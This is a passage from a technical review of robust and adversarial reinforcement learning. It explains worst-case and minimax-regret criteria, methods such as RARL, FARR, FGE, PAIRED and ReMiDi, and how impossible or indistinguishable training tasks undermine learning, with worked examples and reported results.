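
The adversary may also send the agent to states it has never visited. This matters when an agent trains in a simulator and then works in the real world, where things can happen that never happened in the simulator. Lu and colleagues use an example with two states and two actions to prove that learning can then be impossible.

Each episode lasts three steps and starts in the good state, where the agent earns 1 per step. It earns nothing in the bad state. There, one action returns it to the good state with probability p and the other with a lower probability q. The agent never leaves the good state in training, so it does not know which action is which. An adversary with a total-variation set moves the agent from good to bad with probability ρ, so the agent needs to know which action is better to get the best worst-case return.

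Choosing the wrong action lowers the worst-case return by ρ(p − q), which is 0.07 per episode when ρ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.2. An agent that guesses at random loses half of that on average, and more training does not reduce the loss. In a longer version of the example, the total loss of any learning method grows in proportion to ρ, the episode length and the number of episodes. Adding a tiny chance of reaching the bad state in training hardly helps. If that chance is 2^(−H), where H is the episode length, the agent needs exponentially many episodes to learn anything about the state. A simulator that can start in any state solves the problem, as does a dataset that already covers the bad state.

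Researchers who want guarantees without such help usually make an assumption about the worst state. A common one is that there is a fail-state, which pays nothing and which the agent can never leave. Lu and colleagues use a weaker condition, the vanishing minimal value. It requires the best worst-case return from some state to be 0, the lowest possible total when rewards cannot be negative. A state can meet this condition even if it has an exit. If the agent normally escapes with probability ρ, an adversary that can move that much probability can block the escape.

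Under this condition, the theory assumes that an uncontrollable catastrophic state exists. Such a state is a defect in a decision problem, but it makes learning easier. If nothing the agent does in the worst state can improve its worst-case return, it has nothing to learn there and can assign the state a value of 0 without visiting it. The two-state example was hard because the agent could recover from the bad state if it knew how. Under the assumption, Lu and colleagues give an algorithm that learns a nearly optimal worst-case policy from training episodes alone. The number of episodes it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

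Zhang and colleagues need a fail-state for a different reason. Their car has one worst case for its main objective and another for each constraint, and the terms for these worst cases depend on the whole policy. If being far off the track counts as a fail-state, these terms are all 0 and ordinary planning works again. They prove that, for uncertainty sets in general, no Bellman equation of the usual kind can handle constraints and worst cases together.

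Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the application. In a game that ends when the car leaves the track, it is true. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Lu and colleagues apply their algorithm to a warehouse that enters a permanent emergency state if its backlog of orders passes a threshold. A real warehouse might recover from a large backlog, and a planner that treats the emergency as permanent will not learn how to recover.

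Research in 2025 extended these methods to other uncertainty sets, larger problems and games with several players, but the assumption remains. Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, report that one of the main results for large games, by Zheng and Lin, still relies on an assumption about the minimum value. Zhou and Wei's own guarantees for two-player games depend on coverage conditions, which connect data from normal play to the situations that worst-case play would reach.

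### Limiting the adversary across steps

R-contamination lowers the value of later rewards mostly because the risk repeats at every step. In the example of the reward of 3 after 20 steps, an agent that faces a 10 percent chance of being thrown into the worst state at each step has only a 12 percent chance of getting through all 20. If the adversary could interfere at only one step, that chance would be 90 percent. The later reward would then be worth 2.2 today instead of 0.3, and the agent would wait for it.

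Several kinds of uncertainty set restrict the adversary in this way, and Grand-Clément devotes a section of the 2026 notes to three of them. Under the first, called "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", the true probabilities may differ from the estimates in only a limited number of states. Under r-rectangularity, all transitions depend on a small number of common factors, so the adversary cannot change one state's probabilities without affecting others. The third, k-rectangularity, comes from Mannor, Mebel and Xu's *Robust MDPs with k-Rectangular Uncertainty* (2016). It lets the adversary's earlier choices restrict its later ones, but only in a limited number of ways, so that the planner can keep track of them.

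To keep track of what the adversary has already done, the planner must treat the same position on the map as several different states. According to Rigter and colleagues, this greatly enlarges the problem even if the list of possible models is fairly short.

Limiting the number of throws does not help either if a single throw is certain to succeed. An adversary that can move the agent to the worst state once, with probability 1, reduces the later reward to nothing, so the agent again takes the immediate reward of 1. To remove the short-sightedness, the designer has to limit both how often the adversary interferes and how likely each attempt is to succeed.

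### Planning for the smallest regret

Another option is Savage's criterion, minimax regret. Suppose the planner considers two models, one in which nobody interferes and the later reward is worth 2.45 today, and one in which the throws occur at every step and the later reward is worth 0.30. The immediate reward is worth 1 in both. Maximin selects the immediate reward, because 1 is more than 0.30. But taking it has a regret of 1.45 in the first model, while waiting has a regret of only 0.70 in the second, so minimax regret favors waiting. Waiting with probability 2/3 lowers the largest regret to just under 0.5.

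In *Regret-Based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) applied minimax regret to problems in which only the rewards are uncertain. Rigter and colleagues allow the transition probabilities to be uncertain too. They use costs instead of rewards and base their method on a Bellman equation for regret. In a known model, the gap of an action is the extra cost of taking it once and acting optimally afterwards, compared with acting optimally from the start. A policy's regret is the expected sum of the gaps along its path. A cost the agent cannot avoid cancels out of every gap, as it does in the meteor table.

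With several possible models, the method lets an adversary choose a model at each step to maximize the total, which the planner minimizes. Rigter and colleagues describe this as exact for rectangular sets, but it can overstate regret even there. Suppose a traveller can take a ferry that costs 0 or 1.5, or ride a free bus to a junction and then take one of two toll roads, each costing 0 or 1. The three prices are independent. The bus route costs at most 1 more than the cheapest route, while the ferry can cost 1.5 more, so the bus has the smaller maximum regret.

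The method still selects the ferry. At the start, the adversary picks a model in which the ferry is free and both roads cost 1, which gives the bus a gap of 1. At the junction, it switches to a model in which the traveller's road costs 1 and the other is free, which adds 1 to the gap. No single set of prices fits both steps, but the bus's total is now 2, compared with 1.5 for the ferry.

For uncertainty sets that are not rectangular, such as the glider's forecasts, Rigter and colleagues let the adversary change the model only every n steps. In the traveller's case, n = 2 is enough to make the planner choose the bus. A larger n weakens the adversary further, but computing time grows at least exponentially with n.

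Rigter and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of problem, including the glider and a simulated medical task. In the medical task, a doctor chooses among three treatments each day for a patient whose health ranges from 0 to 19, and the outcome is judged by the patient's health on the last day. Each of the task's 250 random versions had 15 possible models of how the patient responds. They divided each method's largest regret by that of the worst method, so lower scores are better. The table gives the average scores for their method when it makes no random choices. The last column repeats the calculation on 100 models that were not used in planning.

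| Steps between changes of model (n) | Largest regret, planning models | Computing time (seconds) | Largest regret, new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.596 | 5.0 | 0.674 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 21.1 | 0.636 |
| 3 | 0.497 | 77.6 | 0.625 |

Each extra step roughly quadruples the computing time. Going from two steps to three lowers the largest regret by 0.041 on the models used for planning but by only 0.011 on new models. An earlier method that finds the best policy without random choices or memory failed to solve the medical problems within its limit of 600 seconds. An approximation that needs less computation performed poorly. It compares each action only with the action that has the best immediate outcome, and in the medical task almost all the consequences of a treatment come later.

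None of these tests included a disaster the agent cannot escape, and the method's assumptions exclude one. Rigter and colleagues assume that some policy is certain to reach the goal eventually, and that any policy without that certainty has infinite cost. If the goal is unreachable in one of the models, every policy has infinite cost there, and regret becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. A designer could avoid this by letting the agent give up at a large but finite cost. The unavoidable part of the cost would then cancel when calculating regret, but the designer would have to choose the cost of giving up.

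## Robots trained against tasks that cannot be done

In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, the adversary is a second program, not just a term in an equation as it is in a robust MDP. This program learns to make a simulated robot fail while the robot learns to succeed. If the simulator allows an impossible task, the program will learn to set it, and the robot will get no practice at anything else.

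### Learning to withstand a learned opponent

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to help robots move from simulators to the real world. Practice in the real world is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, but a simulator never gets the physics exactly right. The method treats each error in the simulator as an unexpected push on the robot. If a real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, the difference acts as an extra force against the robot's motion. A robot that can withstand well-aimed pushes should then cope with errors in the simulator.

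One learner, the protagonist, controls the robot, and the other, the adversary, applies forces to chosen points on the robot's body, such as its feet. Whenever the protagonist receives a reward of r, the adversary receives −r. The training program improves the protagonist against a fixed adversary, then improves the adversary against a fixed protagonist, and repeats. It therefore searches for a maximin policy for the protagonist against everything the adversary could learn to do.

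Pinto and colleagues tried this on five simulated tasks, training 50 policies for each from different random starting points. When tested without an adversary, their best policy for a two-legged walker scored 5,854, against 5,418 for the best from ordinary training. The scores for a running robot called HalfCheetah were 5,444 and 5,093, and the two methods were about level on the other three tasks. The adversarially trained policies also performed better when the experimenters changed a robot's mass or the friction of the floor.

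These results depended on limiting the adversary's strength. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that very large forces make learning unstable and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent success. Suppose one kind of push immediately knocks the robot over, whatever the robot does. As the protagonist learns to withstand the other pushes, the adversary gains less from them and eventually uses only this one. The protagonist then gets the same score for everything it tries, so the scores give no direction for improvement.

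Weakening the adversary does not solve every problem with the method. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites work showing that the two learners may fail to converge even in simple linear control problems, where the task can be achievable.

### The locked cabinet and the lava

When only a single force varies, a designer can lower its maximum until the task becomes possible. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, point out that this is much harder for a system such as a warehouse robot. A detailed simulator would let the adversary put an item out of reach or permanently block an essential corridor, and nobody can write a rule against every such possibility. If the designer allows only a few variations to avoid impossible tasks,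 the robot will be unprepared for ordinary variations that were left out.

Their first example is a small game in which the adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets. The left one is easy to reach, the middle one is harder and the right one is locked. The robot must decide whether to try to fetch the bowl without knowing which cabinet it is in, and it receives a penalty if it tries and fails. In deployment, the bowl will always be in one of the two unlocked cabinets. The robot's payoffs below are illustrative.

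| Robot's choice | Left | Middle | Right (locked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to fetch the bowl | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case is −1 for trying and 0 for doing nothing, so the robot never tries. When the cabinet is locked, the robot cannot get the bowl either way, and the two choices differ only by the small penalty for a failed attempt. This is a near-tie in a hopeless state, like those in the meteor table.

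In Lava World, the robot starts on a small platform surrounded by lava and looks for a goal it cannot see. It loses 1 point for each step that doesn't reach the goal, for at most 20 steps. If it steps into the lava, it loses 15 points and the episode ends, even if the goal is there. The adversary chooses where to put the goal and learns to always put it in the lava.

With the goal in the lava, a robot that stays on the platform to the end scores −20. Jumping in early loses the robot 15 points plus one for each step on the way, so it is the least bad response. Searching the platform for six steps first would lower the score by another 6 points. The trained robot jumps at once, giving up any chance of finding a goal on the platform to save a few points in a situation where it must lose at least 15.

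As in the meteor table, maximin makes one agent do nothing and another act recklessly. Here the robots behave differently because the way to fail with the smallest penalty differs between the two tasks. Doing nothing carries no penalty in the cabinet game, while in Lava World the robot loses a point for every step it delays.

### Charging the adversary for impossible tasks

The repair that Lanier and colleagues propose is called Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning, or FARR. It is a conditional criterion, and the condition is that some policy can do the task well enough. Let θ be a task the adversary can set and U(π, θ) the expected return of policy π on it. The task is feasible if

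max over π of U(π, θ) ≥ λ,

where λ is a threshold that the designer chooses. FARR then replaces the robot's payoff with

- U(π, θ) if θ is feasible
- C if it is not.

The adversary receives the negative of this payoff, and C is larger than any return the robot could earn. The adversary therefore loses more by setting an infeasible task than by setting any feasible one, whatever the robot's policy. Lanier and colleagues prove that, as long as at least one task is feasible, a solution to this game also solves the game in which the adversary may set only feasible tasks. The designer therefore does not have to list the feasible tasks in advance.

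In the cabinet game, let λ be 1 and C be 500. No policy can earn 1 when the bowl is in the locked cabinet, so both entries in that column become 500 and the adversary stops choosing that cabinet. Over the other two cabinets, the worst case is 1 for trying and 0 for doing nothing, so the robot tries. The 500 does not affect the robot's choice, because the robot gets the same amount whatever it does. In Lava World, a λ of −10 makes every goal in the lava infeasible, while the goals on the platform remain feasible.

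Applying the rule requires knowing whether any policy can reach λ on a given task. FARR estimates this by training a separate policy, the evaluator, on that task alone. It keeps a growing collection of robot policies and tasks, and in each round it computes the best random mixture of policies for the robot and of tasks for the adversary. It then trains one new robot policy against the adversary's mixture and adds three randomly chosen tasks, each with its own evaluator. Three of every four training runs are therefore used to estimate feasibility. A complete experiment took 8 to 24 hours in Lava World and about 72 hours with a simulated robot.

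Lanier and colleagues compared FARR with three alternatives: ordinary worst-case training, domain randomization, which trains on tasks drawn at random, and a regret objective like that of PAIRED, a method for generating training environments. They scored each method by its worst result on the feasible tasks. In Lava World, FARR's agent did best. The agent trained with domain randomization learned to jump into the lava, because most of the possible goals were there. The regret objective also fell short of the best worst-case score. FARR depended on adding policies and tasks gradually. When the robot, adversary and evaluator all trained continuously together, their policies cycled and the worst-case score never rose above −9.

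The other tests used HalfCheetah, the walker and a one-legged hopper. The adversary set two numbers that controlled the distribution of random horizontal pushes on the robot's torso, and some settings made progress virtually impossible. Lanier and colleagues used thresholds of −1,000, 0 and 1,000 for HalfCheetah and of 200, 400 and 600 for the other two robots. Without FARR, the adversary consistently chose settings that were infeasible at all of these thresholds, and the robots failed to learn. With FARR, the adversary mixed moderate settings with others at the edge of what was feasible, and the robots did well across the thresholds. Domain randomization and the regret objective did well only in some cases, such as the hopper with a threshold of 600. Only the easier settings are feasible at a high threshold, which may be why an adversary mattered less there.

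To check these results, the experimenters needed to know reliably which settings were feasible, so they trained seven policies on each of 121 settings, or 847 policies per robot. That is practical when a task has two adjustable numbers, but a warehouse might have hundreds. FARR also looks for difficult tasks by random guessing, and Lanier and colleagues say that larger problems would need a more efficient search.

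### A failure does not prove that a task is impossible

FARR's estimates of feasibility can be wrong, mostly by classing feasible tasks as impossible. An evaluator can easily fail to learn a feasible task, which makes the task look impossible. But it cannot outperform the best possible policy, so an impossible task can look feasible only through chance variation in the evaluator's measured score. When FARR wrongly classes a task as impossible, it penalizes the adversary for setting it. The adversary then stops setting the task and the robot never practises it, so the robot may be unable to handle a danger it could have learned to handle.

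*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) addresses this problem for tasks in which an agent must avoid unsafe states, such as collisions. In the paper's setting, an episode ends with a reward of −1 as soon as the agent enters an unsafe state, and all other rewards are 0, so a policy's return under any given conditions is either 0 or −1.

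Suppose the adversary can choose the weather and a car's initial speed. In a bad enough snowstorm at a high enough speed, every policy loses control of the car. Every policy's worst case is then −1, so all of them are optimal, including one that crashes on a dry road. This is an exact tie, whereas the cabinet game had a near-tie. Training on that snowstorm alone would also teach the car nothing about driving in good weather.

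So and colleagues instead look for the largest set of conditions in which a policy can always stay safe. They write Θ for the set of all conditions and look for a subset Θ′ that solves

maximize the size of Θ′, subject to some policy being safe for every θ in Θ′.

The program needs no separate λ, because the agent either stays safe or does not. But the program must find the set Θ′ while it is still learning the policy.

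Under the deterministic dynamics that So and colleagues assume, the same actions under the same conditions always have the same result, so one safe run proves that the conditions are feasible. A crash doesn't prove that they are infeasible, because a better policy might have survived. A program can therefore collect confirmed examples of feasible conditions but not of infeasible ones, which rules out the usual way of training a classifier.

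Their method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), trains its classifier on a mixture of two kinds of example. A fraction α comes from a store of all the conditions in which the agent has ever stayed safe, and these always count as feasible. The rest come from the agent's latest runs and are labelled by what happened, so a crash counts as infeasible even though the label may be wrong. For given conditions, let d be how often they appear in the store, ρ how often they appear in the latest runs, and s the current policy's probability of staying safe. A perfectly trained classifier would estimate the probability of feasibility as

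[αd + (1 − α)ρs] / [αd + (1 − α)ρ].

If the conditions are impossible, both d and s are 0, so the estimate is 0 and the classifier never labels them feasible. Suppose instead that the agent once stayed safe in some conditions but now always crashes in them. With α = 0.5 and d equal to ρ, the stored success keeps the estimate at 0.5, just high enough to count as feasible under So and colleagues' cutoff. If the conditions are three times as common in the store as in the latest runs, the estimate is 0.75.

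The classifier has no such help with feasible conditions that the agent has never survived. There too d and s are both 0, so the estimate is 0, as it is for impossible conditions. FGE therefore trains most on the conditions that the classifier marks as infeasible, whereas FARR removes such tasks from training. In the FGE experiments, 88 percent of training episodes started in conditions marked infeasible, 10 percent came from a "rehearsal" list of feasible conditions that had given the agent trouble, and 2 percent came from the original distribution. Whenever the agent survives in new conditions, the program adds them to the store.

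The drawback is a lot of practice on conditions that really are impossible. In one toy task, 90 percent of starting positions are easy, 9.99 percent are impossible and 0.01 percent are hard but feasible. Once the classifier marks the easy positions as feasible, about one exploratory start in 1,000 lands on a hard position, up from one in 10,000 under random sampling, and the other 999 are wasted on impossible positions.

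### How the methods compare

So and colleagues tested FGE on five main tasks, including driving on a circular track with two other cars and flying an aircraft in formation. In two further tasks, the agent had to land a spacecraft using camera images. Their main measure, coverage gain, is the share of conditions in which a method stays safe, counting only conditions that at least one method learned to survive but domain randomization never did.

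FGE had the highest coverage gain on all five main tasks, and on the harder ones the other methods fell short by 40 to 90 percent. In one task, a hopping robot had to stay upright after starting at different points above two platforms separated by a small gap. FGE first learned the easy starts on the platforms, then devoted about a third of its training episodes to the gap and eventually learned to recover there. Another method, which favours conditions where several estimates of the agent's prospects disagree, did not concentrate on the gap, and its robot was still unsafe there at the end.

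The comparison included a version of Pinto and colleagues' method in which the adversary sets the conditions once, at the start of an episode. This version had the second-highest coverage gain on three of the five tasks, but it also failed most often in conditions that domain randomization could handle, which So and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The adversary finds difficult cases, but the agent can lose the ability to handle easy ones. FGE's rehearsal list guards against this, and training became unstable in the toy task when the experimenters removed the list.

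As explained above, FARR did poorly because its evaluators train on one set of conditions at a time, and some conditions may be too hard to learn without first learning easier ones. So and colleagues allowed each evaluator 50,000 training steps, whereas Lanier and colleagues gave each policy 6 or 7 million in their robot experiments. If the two papers count steps the same way, FARR had less than 1 percent of its original budget for judging feasibility. The test is therefore weak evidence about what FARR could do with plenty of computing time. With a fixed budget, though, training each evaluator for longer means testing fewer conditions.

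PAIRED makes a similar error. It estimates regret by comparing the agent with a second agent trained to do better. Early in training, both crash under hard conditions, so the estimated regret is 0 and PAIRED does not prioritise those conditions for training. Another method, SFL, prioritises conditions with a high p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. That value is also 0 when the agent always fails.

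In the scoring used by So and colleagues, a condition counts as feasible if any method survived it in any run. A condition that every method wrongly treated as hopeless therefore doesn't lower any method's score. FGE's coverage was close to 100 percent on every task, so it handled nearly everything that any tested method could handle.

FGE also relies on deterministic dynamics. On a road with random gusts of wind, one safe run might be luck. The designer would have to decide how likely safety must be for the conditions to count as feasible, and the program would need many runs to estimate that probability. So and colleagues leave this extension to future work.

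### Who sets the threshold

In FARR, the designer sets λ. Lanier and colleagues recommend taking the best average return the agent could get in each situation it will actually meet, and setting λ to the lowest of these. Sometimes the task itself suggests a value, as when every achievable delivery earns at least a certain reward. Otherwise the designer has to search for one, but Lanier and colleagues argue that one number is easier to adjust than hundreds of limits on what the adversary may do.

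In Lava World, a robot that stays on the platform never scores below −20, so lowering λ from −10 to −20 would make every task count as feasible, including those with the goal in the lava, and the robot would jump again. Raising λ towards 0 would exclude goals that the robot can reach, starting with the farthest. The robot would then have no training for those goals, even if the program judged every task's feasibility perfectly.

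A threshold also does not measure how badly an agent fails. Excluding an unavoidable failure from training is therefore harmless only if the agent can do nothing to make it less severe. Suppose a car on ice cannot avoid hitting a barrier but can slow from 100 to 40 kilometres per hour first. In So and colleagues' setting both crashes score −1, so the score gives the car no reason to brake. FARR's rewards could distinguish the two crashes, but if even the slower one falls below λ, the adversary will avoid the situation and the car will get no practice in it.

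Even with a well-chosen threshold, there may be no single policy that succeeds at every feasible task. Suppose a flood has closed one of two roads and a driver cannot tell which. Each case is feasible because the other road is open, but either road the driver picks may be the closed one. Both choices again have the same worst case, and the driver can do no better than toss a coin, which gives an even chance of arriving. The robots in FARR face this difficulty because they do not observe θ. The method of So and colleagues avoids it by giving the policy θ as an input, so the policy can respond differently to each set of conditions.

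### Weakening the adversary instead of excluding tasks

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. Their example is a robot crossing a narrow bridge while an adversary interferes with its sensors or movements. If the robot could take another route at little extra cost, strong interference near the bridge would usefully teach it to go round. If the bridge is the only route, the same interference makes the task impossible. The adversary should therefore be weaker where the robot has no alternative.

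For each situation and action, let N be the best return the robot can achieve without interference and W the best it can achieve against the strongest permitted adversary. Schott and colleagues allow only interference that leaves the robot able to achieve at least

W + α(N − W),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. (It has nothing to do with the α in FGE.) At α = 0 the adversary has its full strength, and at α = 1 it must leave the robot's best achievable return intact. No task drops out of training, but the adversary can no longer make one hopeless if it is possible without interference.

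If the adversary can reduce every action to the same minimum, W is the same everywhere. The formula then ranks the actions by N alone, so the robot chooses as it would with no adversary. This breaks the tie, but without any preference for safer routes. When W does vary, the robot takes a safer route if the gain in W is more than about α/(1 − α) times the loss in N. At α = 0.6, for example, a detour that loses 2 points in normal conditions must improve the worst case by more than 3.

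Schott and colleagues show the effect in a grid with one goal and several cells that carry a penalty. An ordinary worst-case planner avoided the path to the goal, while a planner using their rule with α = 0.3 reached the goal. They also trained HalfCheetah against interference with its sensors. An α of 0.6 gave the best results and scored higher than training against interference of fixed or random strength, whether or not the test included interference. They left interference with the robot's movements to future work.

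The method still needs an estimate of the best achievable return, and for HalfCheetah this came from a slightly older copy of the policy in training. If that copy has not yet learned to cope with some kind of interference, the estimate will be low and the program will weaken the adversary there. The robot then trains against a weaker form of interference that it might have learned to handle at full strength.

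## Maze-solving agents trained to minimize regret

Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning needs a threshold to keep its adversary away from impossible tasks. An adversary rewarded for the agent's regret doesn't need one, because even the best policy fails on an impossible task, so the agent's regret there is zero.

### Letting a program build the training levels

A warehouse robot that will work in many buildings has to practise on many simulated floor plans. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes how a program can choose these plans. The developer supplies a simulator with some settings left open, such as the positions of the walls, and the program, called the generator, fills them in. Researchers call each complete choice of settings a level, and the approach unsupervised environment design.

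Each way of choosing levels corresponds to a rule for making decisions when probabilities are unknown. A generator that picks levels at random, as in domain randomization, treats them all as equally likely. One that picks the levels where the agent scores worst trains it for maximin, and one that picks the levels where the agent's regret is largest trains it for minimax regret.

Dennis and colleagues prove that when success scores clearly higher than failure, and some policy succeeds on every solvable level, every minimax-regret policy does too. Specifically, the gap between the worst success and the best failure must exceed the spread of scores within either group. A policy that succeeds on every solvable level then has a regret smaller than the gap, while a policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap.

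Maximin lacks this property because, as in the cabinet game, a slightly smaller penalty on an impossible level can decide its choice. Maximizing the average can also select a policy that fails completely on one level. Suppose one policy scores 75 on each of five levels, while five other policies each score 0 on a different level and 100 on the rest. The other five have the higher average, 80 against 75. Among these six policies, minimax regret selects the first, because its largest regret is 25 and each of the others has a largest regret of 100.

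Computing regret exactly requires the best possible return on each level, which developers rarely know. The method of Dennis and colleagues, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), uses a second learning agent as a stand-in. The agent that the developer wants to train is the protagonist, and the stand-in is the antagonist. On a level θ, the estimated regret is

U(antagonist, θ) − U(protagonist, θ),

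where U is the return. The generator and the antagonist learn to make this difference large, and the protagonist learns to make it small. Because single runs are noisy, both agents play each level several times, and the program subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best.

If the generator walls in the goal, both agents score 0 and the generator gets no reward. The same could happen with a generator that built teammates instead of mazes, for example to train an agent to work with strangers. All agents would do equally badly with a teammate who sabotages every plan, so the regret would be zero.

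The generator is rewarded only for levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. Its reward is highest for the easiest such level, because the agents receive more for reaching the goal quickly. In the maze experiments, an agent that reaches the goal at step M of at most T receives 1 − 0.9 × M/T. With T = 250, if the protagonist fails, the generator receives 0.91 for a maze that the antagonist solves in 25 steps and 0.64 for one that it solves in 100. Once the protagonist has learned the short mazes, the generator has to build longer ones, so the difficulty rises with the protagonist's skill.

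Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist follows a minimax-regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which the generator and antagonist coordinate on the best response to the protagonist. Without that coordination, they prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. Two agents that both fail every difficult maze would meet that weaker condition.

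### The maze experiment

The generator placed the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. The agent saw only a window of five by five squares, so it had to explore. For comparison, Dennis and colleagues trained agents on random mazes and on mazes from a minimax generator, which received the negative of the agent's return as its reward and had no antagonist.

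PAIRED's generator built solvable mazes with longer and longer paths, and its agents learned to solve them. Agents trained against the minimax generator did not learn to solve longer paths than agents trained on random mazes. The experimenters then tested all the agents on mazes designed by people, which none of the agents had seen. The table gives the share of trials in which agents reached the goal in the two hardest of these mazes. Each method had five training runs, with ten trials per run.

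| Source of training mazes | Labyrinth (%) | Maze (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40 | 18 |
| Minimax generator | 10 | 0 |
| Random placement | 0 | 0 |

PAIRED's agents still failed most of these trials, and the results come from only five training runs. But a later experiment counted the impossible mazes that a minimax generator chose, and it confirms the explanation for that generator's poor results. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in similar mazes. When they placed the cheese in a corner and the walls at random, about 18 percent of the mazes were unsolvable because the mouse could not reach the cheese. When a generator kept the mazes with the lowest returns, about 80 percent of those it stored were unsolvable in most versions of the experiment. The mouse trained on them did not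 learn to handle even ordinary mazes. Regret-based generators quickly discarded the unsolvable mazes.

Dennis and colleagues found the same contrast with a simulated hopping robot. The adversary could twist the robot's joints, at first with a tenth of the robot's strength and, after 300 rounds of training, with all of it. From then on, the minimax adversary held the robot's return at zero. PAIRED's adversary kept the task possible, and the robots trained against it performed better when mass and friction changed.

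A generator of this kind no longer gains anything by making impossible levels, but they can still prevent it from learning. In another version of the maze experiment, the generator went through the grid square by square and could put a wall in every one. PAIRED's agents then learned to solve paths of only about two steps, compared with about 15 in the main version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained generator that can place walls this freely builds mostly impossible mazes. Both agents score 0 on all of them, so the generator's reward is the same for each and doesn't indicate which change would help.

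### Two mazes that look the same

In a T-maze, the agent walks up a corridor and must turn left or right. The goal is invisible, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. The generator can put the goal on either side, and the agent cannot tell the two mazes apart. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* uses this example to show that an agent minimizing regret can also face a worst case it cannot control.

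An agent that always turns left has a regret of 0 in one T-maze and 2 in the other. An agent that tosses a coin has a regret of 1 in both, and no policy has a smaller maximum regret. The generator can also build ordinary mazes, where the reward is 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing. The table gives the regrets of three policies.

| Policy | T-maze, goal left | T-maze, goal right | Worst ordinary maze |
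|---|---|---|---|
| Always turn left; solve ordinary mazes | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Toss a coin; solve ordinary mazes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin; fail every ordinary maze | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The last two policies both have a maximum regret of 1, so minimax regret ranks them equally, even though one of them never solves an ordinary maze. The meteor table had the same tie, but in payoffs. Using regret removes the meteor from the comparison because no action could have done better when it struck. The T-maze remains because an agent that knew where the goal was would have succeeded. An agent that doesn't know can't avoid some regret, which researchers call irreducible regret.

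A generator that maximizes regret will build only the two T-mazes. The agent has nothing more to learn from them, and it gets no practice on ordinary mazes, where it could still improve. An attacker who blanked a robot's camera would create the same problem, because very different rooms would then look identical to the robot.

### A refinement for the remaining levels

An agent that tries to avoid the problem by minimizing its largest regret afresh in each situation, counting only the levels that are still possible, can end up ignoring good evidence. For example, an agent might have to bet $100 on which of two levels it is in, after seeing a signal that is right 99 percent of the time. Betting with the signal wins $98 on average in either level, so the agent's regret is $2. But both levels are still possible after the signal, so an agent that considers only its largest regret from that point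 will toss a coin, which gives it a regret of $100 in each level.

*Refining Minimax Regret* proposes a different criterion, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, which settles the agent's behaviour in rounds:

1. Find a minimax-regret policy and the levels that the generator chooses against it at equilibrium.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation it could meet on those levels, where a situation includes everything the agent has seen and done so far.
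3. Let the generator choose only from the other levels, and minimize the largest regret there by changing the agent's behaviour in the remaining situations.
4. Repeat until the generator has chosen every level.

In the example, the first round commits the agent to a coin toss in the T-mazes. Ordinary mazes look different from T-mazes, so the agent can learn to solve them in the next round, which produces the middle policy in the table. The paper proves that the refinement never increases the agent's overall maximum regret. Each round also lowers the largest regret on the levels not yet chosen, or leaves it unchanged.

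The rounds break exact ties, but they can still lead to a bad choice when two actions are nearly tied. Suppose every level starts in the same room with two doors. Choosing the left door lowers regret by 0.01 in the T-mazes but raises it by 0.8 in ordinary mazes. The maximum regret is then 1 for going left and 1.01 for going right, both from the T-mazes, so the first round fixes the left door. Later rounds cannot change that choice because the starting room looks the same in every level, so the agent goes left in ordinary mazes too.

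The Refining Minimax Regret Distributions (ReMiDi) algorithm puts the criterion into practice. It builds on prioritized level replay, which generates random levels, stores those with the highest regret and trains the agent on them. ReMiDi starts a new store after a fixed amount of training. It excludes any level that the agent could not distinguish at any point from a level in an earlier store, and it updates the policy only on the parts of a run that the agent can distinguish from the earlier levels.

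In an experiment where equal numbers of T-mazes and ordinary mazes were available, ordinary level replay trained its agents almost entirely on T-mazes, and they did poorly on a standard set of test mazes. ReMiDi's agents solved more of the test mazes. The result was similar when the generator could blindfold the agent, though agents trained with ordinary replay still solved many of the mazes.

In a game with 64 levers, one lever is correct, and the agent may or may not see which. The reward is 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other if the agent can see the answer, or 10 and −10 if it can't. Guessing when the answer is hidden has a regret of about 19.7, while always pulling a wrong lever when the answer is visible has a regret of only 2. An agent can therefore satisfy minimax regret while ignoring an answer it can see. Ordinary replay produced an agent that was effectively random, whereas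 ReMiDi's agent always pulled the correct lever when it could see which one it was.

The last experiment used simulated robots. On some levels, the robot had to walk forward while a disturbance altered its actions. On the others, it had to guess a hidden action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000, after which the episode ended. The table shows the trained robots' average return over ten runs when they walked without disturbances.

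| Training method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level replay by regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Level replay by worst return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Choosing levels by regret did no better here than choosing them by worst return, because both methods trained mainly on the guessing task.

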